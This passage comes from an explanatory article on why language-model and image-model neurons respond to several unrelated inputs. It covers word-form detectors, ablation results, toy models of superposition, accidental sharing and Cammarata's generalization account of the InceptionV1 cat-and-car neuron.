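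In GPT-2 the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the twelfth. By the formula above, the word accounts for about 87 percent of F + M in the first layer and still about 65 percent in the twelfth. Between those layers, the ratio falls to 0.42 in the eighth, rises to 0.46 in the tenth, and then falls again. Pythia-12B and Llama-2-13B both start at 0.91 and fall below 0.3.

This is roughly what we would expect if neurons add a token term to a context term. Two sentences with the same word have the same token term for that word, and early in the model little distinguishes them. As attention brings in more context, the difference in meaning gradually affects the neurons more.

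Inheritance from the token's vector seems to explain most of the neurons' tendency to fire on particular words. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the neurons do more than inherit the word, and in GPT-2 the first layer's ratio (0.74) is higher than the ratio for the raw token vectors, before any layer has processed them (0.71). But the difference is small, every later layer is below both figures, and in BERT and ELECTRA even the first layer is below the figure for the token vectors.

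Repeating the experiment with 20 nouns from Wikipedia again showed that a shared word matters more than a shared meaning. In GPT-2 the ratio now ranged from 0.98 to 0.57, so it depends a good deal on the choice of words and text.

#### Single neurons that ignore meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa scored each neuron by dividing the difference between its average activations on a word's two meanings by the typical spread of its activations within one meaning. They called a neuron sense-selective if it scored above 2 and sense-blind if it scored below 0.5. For example, a neuron that averages 2.0 on "bank" when it means a riverbank and 1.9 when it means a lender, with a spread of 0.5, scores 0.2 and is sense-blind. Fewer than 1 percent of neurons in each layer of GPT-2 were sense-selective.

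They also looked for word-form detectors, neurons that fire for a particular word whatever it means. They ignored the meaning labels and picked the neurons that fired most consistently on a given word and most differently from their firing on other words. In GPT-2, 67.3 percent of these detectors were sense-blind and only 0.1 percent were sense-selective. The remaining third fell in between, firing for the word but at a level that varied somewhat with its meaning.

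This result is only partly free of the circularity they say it avoids. The search for detectors used no information about meaning, as they point out, but it chose neurons for consistency, which favours sense-blind ones. A neuron that fires at 4 on one meaning of "bank" and at 1 on the other is inconsistent across sentences with "bank", so the search would tend to miss it. The near absence of sense-selective detectors is therefore unsurprising, and the 67.3 percent is probably higher than a more neutral search would give.

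The ablation experiments test whether the distinction affects the model's predictions. For each of 53 words, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of groups of 142 GPT-2 neurons at that word with the neurons' average activations. They then measured the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error (higher is worse).

| Group of neurons | Change on sentences with meaning A | Change on sentences with meaning B |
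|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ablating the selective neurons mostly harmed predictions for one meaning, while ablating the sense-blind ones had little effect on either. But ablating random neurons changed perplexity on meaning A by 0.64, more than the 0.55 for the neurons selective for that meaning. The 2.62 stands out clearly, but the 0.55 could be noise. A separate test gives more reassuring evidence, measuring GPT-2's success at telling the meanings apart, which averaged 73 percent. Ablating the selective neurons lowered it by 8 percentage points, and ablating the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1.

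Ablating selective neurons changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as ablating other groups of neurons in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 or 13 billion.

Sense-blind neurons may still be useful. A neuron that detects "match" could help with tasks that don't depend on whether the match is a matchstick or a game, such as predicting the word's next appearance. When Ait Hou and Hwa ablated the sense-blind neurons for "match" in one layer, predictions for both meanings suffered about equally. They accept that such neurons may represent the word before the model has determined its meaning, and object only to counting them as evidence of superposition.

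The label "blind" also describes each neuron individually. A simple classifier that read only sense-blind neurons did no better than chance at telling meanings apart in the SemCor sentences. But on the 20 Wikipedia nouns, a similar classifier reached 83.6 percent with sense-blind neurons and 89.8 percent with selective ones. Part of that 83.6 percent may come from guessing the common meaning, but small differences across many neurons could also add up to useful information.

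#### How much apparent polysemanticity this explains

The 67.3 percent is a share of word-form detectors, so it doesn't establish Ait Hou and Hwa's claim that most neurons flagged as polysemantic are word detectors. We would also need to know what share of the flagged neurons are word-form detectors, and the paper's own correction suggests that this share is small. The correction lowers the polysemanticity score of any neuron among the 50 best detectors for some word, by an amount that depends on the lexical ratio of the neuron's layer. It reclassifies 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 and 10.4 percent on average across layers.

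They call these figures a conservative lower bound, since 50 detectors per word is only about 1.6 percent of a layer. Another of their measurements suggests a higher rate. Among pairs of inputs that activated the same flagged neuron, about 57 percent shared a word form. But they warn against treating this as a general rate, because their dataset consists of sentences chosen for repeating ambiguous words, which makes shared words much more common than in ordinary text.

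The correction also needs sentences labeled by meaning, so researchers can't yet apply it to a model's neurons across ordinary text. It also only addresses triggers that share a word. The Pythia neuron that fires on "factors" after "prime" and on "Coven" after "International" would still be polysemantic, because its triggers have no word in common.

SAEs have the same problem. Between 18 and 36 percent of the SAE directions that were active on these ambiguous words didn't distinguish their meanings, and an SAE with four times as many directions did about the same.

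In one of Ait Hou and Hwa's examples, a direction responds similarly to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and is active on 47.5 percent of all inputs. They say it represents word form, but that seems doubtful, because a direction that responds to 232 words can hardly identify any one of them. It may track something very common that has little to do with words or their meanings.

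### Explaining the leftover firing

A researcher who has found a neuron's main pattern still has to explain why it fires on tokens that don't fit, such as "hereby" in the invented example's wedding speech. There are at least four possible explanations: the firing is useful evidence, it is left over from early processing, it is interference that later layers cancel, or it serves a second function. Ablating the neuron on those tokens only is a good first step.

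If the firing is useful, ablating the neuron should make the model's predictions worse in the same way as it does in the main pattern. "I hereby declare" is formal language even at a wedding, and formal words may well come next. Without the neuron, the model would give those words too little probability, just as it would in a contract. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a real case, a neuron for the *Titanic* that an automated tool labeled as having several unrelated functions. The neuron was often firing where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the text before each firing.

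Cammarata says that apparent second functions almost always turn out like this when he examines them closely. His essay is informal, so this is more his experience than a measurement. He also finds that when neurons fire weakly, it tends to be on related material. The *Titanic* neuron fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Such relations can be hard to spot from the text alone. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to fire on "do it yourself" because its abbreviation, "diy", contains "iy".

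The firing could instead be left over from early processing. The token's vector is in the residual stream before attention adds anything, so an early neuron may respond to the word simply because it is present. If so, ablating the firing should change the final predictions very little. The neuron should also fire on the word in every context, and neurons in later layers with the same main pattern should fire on it less. The falling lexical ratio is consistent with this explanation, but it is an average over whole layers and many words, so we can't use it to determine whether any particular stray firing is left over from early processing.

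Interference is harder to identify. Suppose the legal neuron's firing on "hereby" in a wedding speech is a mistake, and a later neuron compensates by firing at 1.5 on every "hereby" with the output vector −v. The two contributions cancel exactly in the wedding speech and leave 3.0 times v in a contract, so the model loses little.

Ablating the legal neuron in the wedding speech would now make the predictions worse, because it would leave −1.5 times v with nothing to balance it. The researcher could easily conclude that the firing had been useful. If the later neuron responds to v in the stream instead of to the word "hereby", it will stop firing as soon as the legal neuron does. Ablating the legal neuron will then seem to have no effect, as it would with a residue. In both cases, the researcher can settle the question by ablating the later neuron and keeping the legal one. If the model then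 predicts legal language in the wedding speech, the later neuron was cancelling a real error. If the predictions don't change, cancellation by that neuron is not the explanation.

The last possibility is that the neuron has a second function. Ablating the neuron should then make predictions worse in a way unrelated to the main pattern. The neuron has only one output vector, so both functions have to use v, or −v if the neuron is gated. Later layers could still process the same vector differently depending on what else is in the residual stream.

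A neuron that fires on two unrelated topics may still have only one effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the token "John". Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This figure covers what a neuron adds in a single firing, so it doesn't measure how often a neuron does one thing in one text and something different in another, as a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode might.

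Some neurons seem more likely to have a second function. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into narrower subunits, describes three in the sixteenth layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. One responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method split each neuron into 19 to 24 subunits. Some subunits have written descriptions, which include patterns as specific as sports scores, music releases and cell biology. Sports scores are hard to interpret as weak evidence of web styling, but these descriptions are based on the texts that activate the neurons, and the example of "John" shows that very different texts can require the same output. To show that one of these neurons has two functions, researchers would have to ablate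 it separately on each kind of text and find that different predictions get worse.

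## Superposition: sharing neurons because there are too few

One explanation for neurons with unrelated triggers is that models don't have enough neurons. If a layer has more features to represent than neurons, some neurons have to take part in representing several. Researchers had speculated about this for years before Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked it out in very small networks. The hypothesis rests on four premises:

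1. There are more useful features than neurons.
2. Each feature is rarely present.
3. Rare features seldom occur together.
4. Sharing neurons therefore costs less than leaving features out.

If all four are true, training should produce shared neurons, because it favours whatever lowers the model's prediction error.

It seems plausible that useful features outnumber neurons, but this is hard to check because nobody has a list of the features. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each layer, and one could easily name more people, places and products than that, each of which affects which words come next. But a model may not need a separate feature for each of them, because it could represent a narrow idea by combining several broad ones, as in the flamenco example above. Sparse autoencoders don't show how many features there are either, because researchers choose the number of directions themselves.

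There is better evidence that features are rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King, and Arabic script was rare in Bricken and colleagues' data. But the argument doesn't apply to common features such as "this text is in English", which is true of most tokens in a typical training set.

Rare features seldom occur together if they are independent. Two such features that each occur on 1 percent of tokens occur together on 0.01 percent. Real features often aren't independent. For example, a text that mentions a judge is likely to mention a court too. How much this matters depends on how much error it causes when two features occur together.

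### The smallest case

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through the case of two features and a single dimension. Features A and B are independent, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores one number, h = A − B, and reads A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h).

| Present | Stored number h | Read back as (A, B) | Squared error |
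|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| A only | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| B only | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

Sharing fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². The error is then 2, so the expected error is 2p². The network could instead store A perfectly and always guess that B is absent. That gives an error of 1 whenever B is present, so the expected error is p. With p = 0.01, the expected error is 0.01 if the network leaves B out and 0.0002 if it shares, which is 50 times less. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

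This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of sharing, because a network that leaves B out could guess B's average value, p, instead of 0. Its expected error would then be p(1 − p), or 0.0099 in the example, and sharing would be better only when p is below one third. This makes almost no difference for rare features.

The result depends on ReLU. Suppose the network estimates A as h and B as −h without ReLU. Whenever A is present alone, the estimate of B is −1, an error that ReLU would have removed. The expected error rises to 2p, twice the error from leaving B out. Even the best linear readout only reduces it to p(1 − p), the same error as dropping B and guessing its average. A purely linear network therefore gains nothing from sharing, however rare the features are.

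We can also drop the assumption that the features are independent. If both are present together with probability r, sharing gives a loss of 2r, while leaving B out still gives a loss of p. Sharing is better when r is less than p/2, that is, when A is present in fewer than half of the cases where B is. So sharing can be better even for features that occur together much more often than chance would suggest. If they never occur together, sharing adds no loss.

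A gated neuron could use this scheme directly, with A on its positive pole and B on its negative pole. ReLU neurons have no negative pole, so they have to share by representing features as combinations of several neurons.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on the same task with more features and more dimensions. The input x is a list of n feature values, which the network compresses into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover:

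h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the compressed space. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so the network reads each feature along the direction it used to write it. The biases b can cancel small errors. In the training data, each feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature i weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

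L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension, at right angles. At 80 percent sparsity it represented four features as two pairs of opposites, like A and B above. At 90 percent it represented all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

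The pentagon shows why the bias is useful. Suppose the directions have length 1 and only one feature is present, with the value 1. Before the bias and ReLU, that feature reads as 1, its two neighbours as 0.31 and the other two as −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 would remove the neighbours' readings too, but would also lower the correct one to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks use a slight negative bias and adjust the lengths of the directions to compensate.

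In a later version of the experiment, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature the same importance and distinguishes three outcomes. The network may fit the features it represents into the available dimensions without overlap, let them overlap but still leave some features out, or represent every feature.

#### The version with neurons

The compressed numbers in this model are not neurons in the sense used here, because no nonlinearity acts on them separately and so they have no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with ten features, five neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx).

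When features were present at least half the time, every neuron responded to only one feature. When they were present between about 20 and 50 percent of the time, the three most important features kept their own neurons, and the next three shared the remaining two. One feature activated the first shared neuron, another activated the second, and the third activated both. Both neurons are polysemantic, but a later layer can still distinguish the three features from the pair of activations. The scheme fails when the first two of these features occur together, because their input weights are opposites and cancel.

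As the features became rarer still, more neurons became polysemantic. When each feature was present at most 4 percent of the time, the five neurons represented all ten features, using a different pair of neurons for each. Every neuron belonged to four pairs and so responded to four features, which meant that identifying a feature required both neurons in its pair.

These were the best of 1,000 trained networks at each sparsity level, although Elhage and colleagues say that typical ones were often similar. A more serious weakness is that the task only requires copying the input, so the hidden ReLU does nothing useful. If the neurons have biases of their own, training makes those biases large enough that the neurons behave linearly. In a further experiment, networks had to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the nonlinearity. They could do at least this simple computation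 in superposition.

### When a feature gets its own dimension

Some features in these experiments had a dimension to themselves, some shared and some were left out. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked what determines which of these happens to a feature. They measured how much of a dimension each feature gets and called this its capacity:

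Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² ÷ Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. If a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, its capacity is 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or about 2.5, so each capacity is 2/5 and the five add up to 2. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

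Capacity is therefore limited, and training should allocate it where it reduces the loss most. A feature gets more capacity until the benefit of adding a little more falls to the same level as for the other features that share dimensions. A feature whose benefit starts below that level gets no capacity. If the benefit is still above that level when the feature's capacity reaches 1, the feature has a dimension to itself.

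Sharing is optimal only if each extra bit of capacity given to a feature is worth less than the one before. If it is worth more, the best allocation gives some features full capacity and others none. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, features share only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's value after scaling to mean 0 and variance 1, and it is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. For a feature that is present with probability p and, when present, is uniformly distributed over a range centred on zero, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), so sharing becomes possible once p is below 0.6.

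Their formulas also show how wide the range is in which features share dimensions. Suppose six features compete for three dimensions, and five of them have an importance of 1.

| Probability that each feature is present | Sixth feature is ignored if its importance is below | Sixth feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 2.46 |

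A small difference in importance determines whether a common feature is ignored or gets a whole dimension, but when features are rare, the sixth feature shares dimensions over a more than 100-fold range of importance.

These numbers come from one simple model, which squares its neurons' inputs and adds them up into a single number. Scherlis and colleagues compared it with the model of Elhage and colleagues and found that, as a feature becomes more important, both models first ignore it, then have it share dimensions with other features, and finally give it a dimension of its own. But with six features in three dimensions, the Elhage model sometimes made a feature share even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

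The two models also differ in how many features share a neuron. The model of Elhage and colleagues tends to form small separate groups of features, such as pairs pointing in opposite directions, so each neuron would mix only a few features if the neurons lined up with those groups. The model of Scherlis and colleagues puts all the features that share neurons into one large group, so each neuron mixes many. The superposition hypothesis alone therefore doesn't predict whether a shared neuron in a language model should have two meanings or 20.

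### Superposition and polysemanticity are different

Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. Chan (2024) argues in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* that researchers often confuse the two. A network can have polysemantic neurons even without a shortage of dimensions.

The simplest example has two features and two neurons. If the features' directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, they become about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and each neuron responds to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, each feature has a capacity of 1, and a later layer can recover both features perfectly with a linear readout. The neurons are polysemantic only because the features' directions don't line up with them.

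A layer of ReLU neurons has less room for this because its activations can't be negative, and two lists of numbers with no negative entries are at right angles only if no neuron is nonzero in both. The second direction above contains −0.71, which a ReLU layer could represent only by lowering the activation of a neuron that was already firing. Gated neurons don't have this limit because their activations can be negative.

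Chan gives two more ways a model could have polysemantic neurons without superposition. It might represent features nonlinearly, so that they don't correspond to directions, or it might use a compositional representation without separate features.

Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons. GPT-2 has many more tokens than entries in its residual stream, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. This overlap does little harm at the start of the residual stream, because only one token is present at each position. Among neurons, though, superposition does imply polysemanticity. According to a glossary by the researcher Neel Nanda, which Chan quotes, this is because there are more features than neurons, so some neurons must respond to several features.

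To tell superposition from a mere rotation, we need to know the features' directions. Under the definition Shi and colleagues use, the directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to within a chosen error. If more features meet these conditions than the layer has dimensions, the layer holds more features than it could without overlap. We can't determine the directions or the number of features from a list of the topics each neuron responds to.

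### Neurons shared by accident

Features can also share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to a network's random weights before training.

Their model is similar to that of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many neurons as features, and its training includes a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. At the start, each feature has a small random weight on every neuron. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its current size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same fixed amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until each feature has only one neuron left, usually the one that had the largest weight for that feature at the start.

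Sometimes two features have the same winning neuron. If their weights have the same sign, each feature makes the other appear present, and this interference pushes the weaker one off the neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, ReLU removes the interference, as it did for A and B, so both features stay and the neuron remains polysemantic.

We can estimate how often this happens. With m neurons, two given features have the same winner with probability 1/m, and their weights have opposite signs half the time. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about:

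n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives 64 shared neurons, a quarter of the neurons. With 4,096 neurons, or 16 per feature, there should still be about four. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the number of polysemantic neurons followed the formula fairly closely.

The experiment assumes that exactly one feature is present at a time, so the two features on a shared neuron never collide. If they did, the network would make errors, which would push training to move one of them. Two independent features that each occur with probability p collide with probability p², so this pressure would be weak when features are rare. Lecomte and colleagues consider the assumption fairly realistic because most unrelated features seldom occur together, but the formula doesn't show how many collisions it would take to separate a pair.

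It is also unclear how much of this carries over to language models, which don't usually train with such a penalty. But Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can lead to the same result. They present their account as an addition to the superposition explanation, and a large model could easily have shared neurons of both kinds.

In this model, a shared neuron has one feature on its positive side and another on its negative side. The neuron as a whole is therefore polysemantic, although each side has only one meaning when counted separately.

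### Which features should share a neuron

If sharing neurons causes errors because features collide, features that rarely occur together should be the ones that share. Elhage and colleagues tested this by linking features in the training data. When two features were never present together, the network tended to give them opposite directions. When two were always present or absent together, it put them at right angles if there was room. With 20 features in ten dimensions, divided into two sets of ten linked features, features in the same set were nearly at right angles, and most overlaps were between the sets.

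When the network had too little room to separate linked features, it placed them side by side. If the features were also fairly common, it merged them and represented little more than their sum. For example, a network without room for both "judge" and "court" might represent them with a single direction.

Superposition therefore predicts that a neuron's unrelated triggers come from different kinds of text. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to several non-English languages, which fits this prediction but supports it only weakly, since almost any two rare features seldom occur together. A neuron that responded to two features that often occur together, such as judges and courts, would be more informative. It would count against superposition unless the model had merged the two into a single legal feature, which the toy model also allows. An account in which neurons are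 shared because their inputs are related would predict such neurons directly.

Training the same model several times from different random weights could help distinguish superposition from accidental sharing. Accidental pairs depend on the initial weights, so they should differ between runs. If co-occurrence in the data determines which features share a neuron, similar groups should appear in each run. But a rare feature may have so many equally suitable partners that the groups differ anyway.

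### What remains unproven for language models

The toy experiments show that superposition can occur in a neural network and is more likely when features are rare. But Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

The main obstacle to measuring superposition in a real model is that nobody knows its true features, whereas in a toy model researchers choose them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that an exact measurement requires knowing these features. Researchers can estimate them with sparse autoencoders, but the feature count then depends on the method as well as the model.

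The toy networks also have a different task from language models, since they mostly store a list of features and recover it. A language model has to predict the next token, and it may not need to recover most features accurately to do so. The amount of data also matters. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) notes that the original experiments covered only networks that had unlimited data and were too small to fit it well. A network that sees the same examples repeatedly may memorise them instead.

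We also don't know how many features are active at once in a language model. In the smallest case there were never more than two, but a single token in a news story could involve a country, a grammatical role, a topic, a tone and many other features. Shi and colleagues review a result for the case where one fixed linear readout must recover every possible combination of active features. For a given accuracy, the number of dimensions needed grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Increasing the total from a million to a trillion would roughly double the width needed, while increasing the number active at once from ten to 20 would roughly quadruple it. So a layer could hold an enormous number of features if few are active at a time. More elaborate decoders can work with less width, but it isn't clear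 that later layers of a language model work like them.

Some evidence does come from language models. Gurnee and colleagues, whose work on Pythia Chan cites, also found that small combinations of polysemantic neurons could identify a concept cleanly. The toy network with five neurons would lead us to expect this, since each of its features was a pair of neurons. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes their further finding that early layers seem to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers have some neurons dedicated to high-level features.

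However, combinations of neurons would also identify concepts if the features were only rotated relative to the neurons. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the best validation of their toy models is whether the predictions agree with what researchers observe about polysemantic neurons. The existence of such neurons is weak evidence for superposition, because superposition was proposed to explain them. More specific predictions are a better test. For example, important and common features should have their own neurons, while rare ones share. Testing even that prediction requires a list of features and an estimate of how important each one is to the model.

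## Generalization: sharing neurons because the inputs are related

According to the superposition hypothesis, unrelated features share a neuron because the model has too few neurons to give each feature its own, and the features rarely occur together. Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues instead that the inputs are related in a way that matters to the model's computation and that human readers have missed. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and it was published without peer review. His employer, Goodfire, is an interpretability company, so it stands to gain if models turn out to be interpretable. But he is also arguing against his own earlier work, since he helped propose superposition and co-wrote the 2020 paper that popularized its best-known example.

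If superposition explains a neuron's mixture of inputs, we can learn almost nothing from the particular mixture, because training could have combined the features in many other ways that work almost equally well. If Cammarata is right, the mixture shows which inputs the model treats as similar.

### One pattern that grows offshoots

Cammarata's central idea is recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one pattern and, during training, develops related offshoots, which can develop offshoots of their own. In the "iy" neuron described above, "diy" was the first offshoot, and it led to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The idea goes back to a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he worked on, but he hadn't yet watched neurons change during training. He says he now has, and that the idea holds everywhere he has looked.

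The arithmetic of training makes this sort of growth plausible. Take a plain neuron that fires on an input x, and suppose that adding more of its output vector v would have improved the model's prediction. In its simplest form, training then moves the neuron's input weights w a small step s in the direction of x (leaving the bias aside):

new w = w + s x

On a different input y, the neuron's sum changes by:

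(w + s x) · y − w · y = s (x · y)

Strengthening the neuron's response to one input therefore strengthens its response to every other input that the model represents similarly at that layer. If x is "diy", the dot product x · y might be 0.6 for "do it yourself" and 0.01 for "avocado", so the response to "do it yourself" grows 60 times as much. Once "do it yourself" makes the neuron fire, training can adjust the neuron on that phrase directly. Training will keep the new trigger if v helps there too, which is likely because similar words tend to follow the phrase and its abbreviation.

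A ReLU neuron that doesn't fire on an input gets no direct adjustment from it, so a new trigger usually has to overlap with an old one to get started. However, the overlap doesn't have to be meaningful. "Avocado" could overlap with "diy" by accident, and if v happened to help there, training could strengthen the overlap.

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also learned by small adjustments of this kind, and they did put unrelated features on the same neuron. But in the basic experiments the features had nothing in common, so the networks had nothing to generalize over. Those experiments therefore can't show which kind of sharing predominates when a network has both related and unrelated inputs.

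Cammarata's argument that it is nearly always the related kind runs roughly like this:

1. The famous examples of arbitrary mixing have ordinary explanations.
2. Neurons acquire new triggers close to the ones they already have.
3. When a network has less room, its neurons become broader instead of more arbitrary.
4. Generalization therefore explains nearly all shared neurons, and a second principle such as superposition isn't needed.

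Most of the evidence for the first and third steps comes from a single image model, while the conclusion covers neural networks in general.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image model Google built in 2014, became the standard example of polysemanticity after *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Cammarata and others, described it. The neuron responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Cats and cars don't seem to have anything in common, so researchers took the neuron as a sign that networks put unrelated things in the same neuron.

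Cammarata had seen the images that excite this neuron hundreds of times. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he describes opening them again and thinking for a few seconds about what one thing they might all show. His answer was a V shape. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both pointed.

Further inputs supported his new reading. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose excite the neuron and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames to the inputs that excite it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* lists two inputs that don't make it fire, a dobermann's face and a snail's shell.

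Some of these examples are much better evidence than others. Foxes look a lot like cats, so anyone who believed in a "cats and cars" neuron would have expected it to fire for them. The pool table and the flames are stronger evidence because they resemble cats and cars only in shape. The snail's shell doesn't help much, since neither description covers it. The dobermann rules out "animal faces", but its head is rather wedge-shaped, so someone who believed in the V shape could easily have predicted that the neuron would fire. To test the V-shape description properly, one would first have to say how sharp the V must be and which way it must point.

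The neuron may also respond to cat legs because two legs can form a V. If so, it should respond when the legs are apart and not when they are parallel.

Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. The neuron may also respond to features other than the V. In an invented version of the neuron, a V shape adds 2 to the sum, fur and headlights add 1.5 each, and the bias is −1. A pool-table corner then produces an activation of 1 and a cat's face 2.5. This neuron fires for any V, but its strongest examples are all cats and cars, so it is partly a V detector and partly a cat and car detector. Researchers could test the real neuron by showing it a cat's face and a bare V on a white background. If fur and headlights added nothing, both images would excite it equally.

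A researcher who suspects that a neuron responds to a V shape will think of pointed objects, and may never try a round one that also activates it. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang says it can be a trap to call a cell a "cat neuron", because the researchers chose the test images by intuition. Wang and Carlos Ponce use generative AI to make test images guided by the cells' responses. The same approach would work for 4e:55, whose activation the experimenter can measure exactly.

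A V-shape detector would be useful to an image model because a later neuron could combine it with fur to recognise a cat, and another could combine it with headlights to recognise a car. This fits Cammarata's current view of neurons, which Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes. He used to think of them as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", but now pays more attention to what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network and what it keeps out. When he is stuck on a neuron, he tries to describe it without listing any nouns.

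He also reports more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If he is right, the V-shape neuron is one of many such neurons, which makes the new reading more credible than if it were the only one.

### The rest of the evidence from InceptionV1

*Zoom In* also contained an example of superposition in a circuit, which is a set of neurons and the connections between them. A neuron that detected cars was connected to a group of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. The toy network with five neurons stored its features similarly.

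Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and storing a feature in superposition only helps if a later part of the network can recover it. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. The pose neurons suggest how that might work. A car and a dog can face the same way, so a car detector can be evidence of a pose that some dog neurons also use.

He adds that he never saw another circuit like this and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published one. The lack of other examples is weaker evidence against superposition than it may seem, because few people would have been looking for such circuits among raw neurons. Researchers who believed that neurons were hopelessly mixed had turned to sparse autoencoders.

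Cammarata and his colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He then retrained the model with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He now finds 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

If too few neurons had caused the mixing, it should have persisted, because the new model has no more neurons and has just as much to learn. That is a strong argument against superposition in this layer. His own explanation is that flaws in the old architecture made the later layers overflow, so that their neurons learned badly. (This means that the old neurons really did fire on messy mixtures, and that the confusion wasn't only in the minds of the people who studied them.)

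There are two reasons for caution. First, "easy to interpret" is Cammarata's own judgement, and he expected his account to be right. Second, InceptionV1 sorts images into about 1,000 categories and has about as many neurons in its last layer, so that layer may never have been very short of neurons. A language model has to handle far more than 1,000 kinds of things.

The smaller versions he trained partly address the second worry. His networks cover a 300-fold range in size, and he finds them readable at every size. In a small network, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in a larger one, different neurons respond to specific kinds. The small networks are a reasonable test of superposition because each category appears in only about 0.1 percent of the training images and seldom alongside another. Toy networks packed unrelated features together most readily under those conditions.

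But the broad car neuron doesn't by itself favour generalization, because the toy networks also merged related features when those features were fairly common and the network had little room. Cammarata doesn't find unrelated categories sharing neurons, which does count against superposition. But a small network could also leave out rare categories, as the toy models allow, so it would help to know which categories the small networks fail to recognise.

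He also retrained the original, flawed architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find. Their responses were spreading too far into neighbouring kinds of input. This supports the second step of the argument in the case where it had seemed least likely to hold, although what counts as "neighbouring" is again a judgement.

### The "pr" neuron

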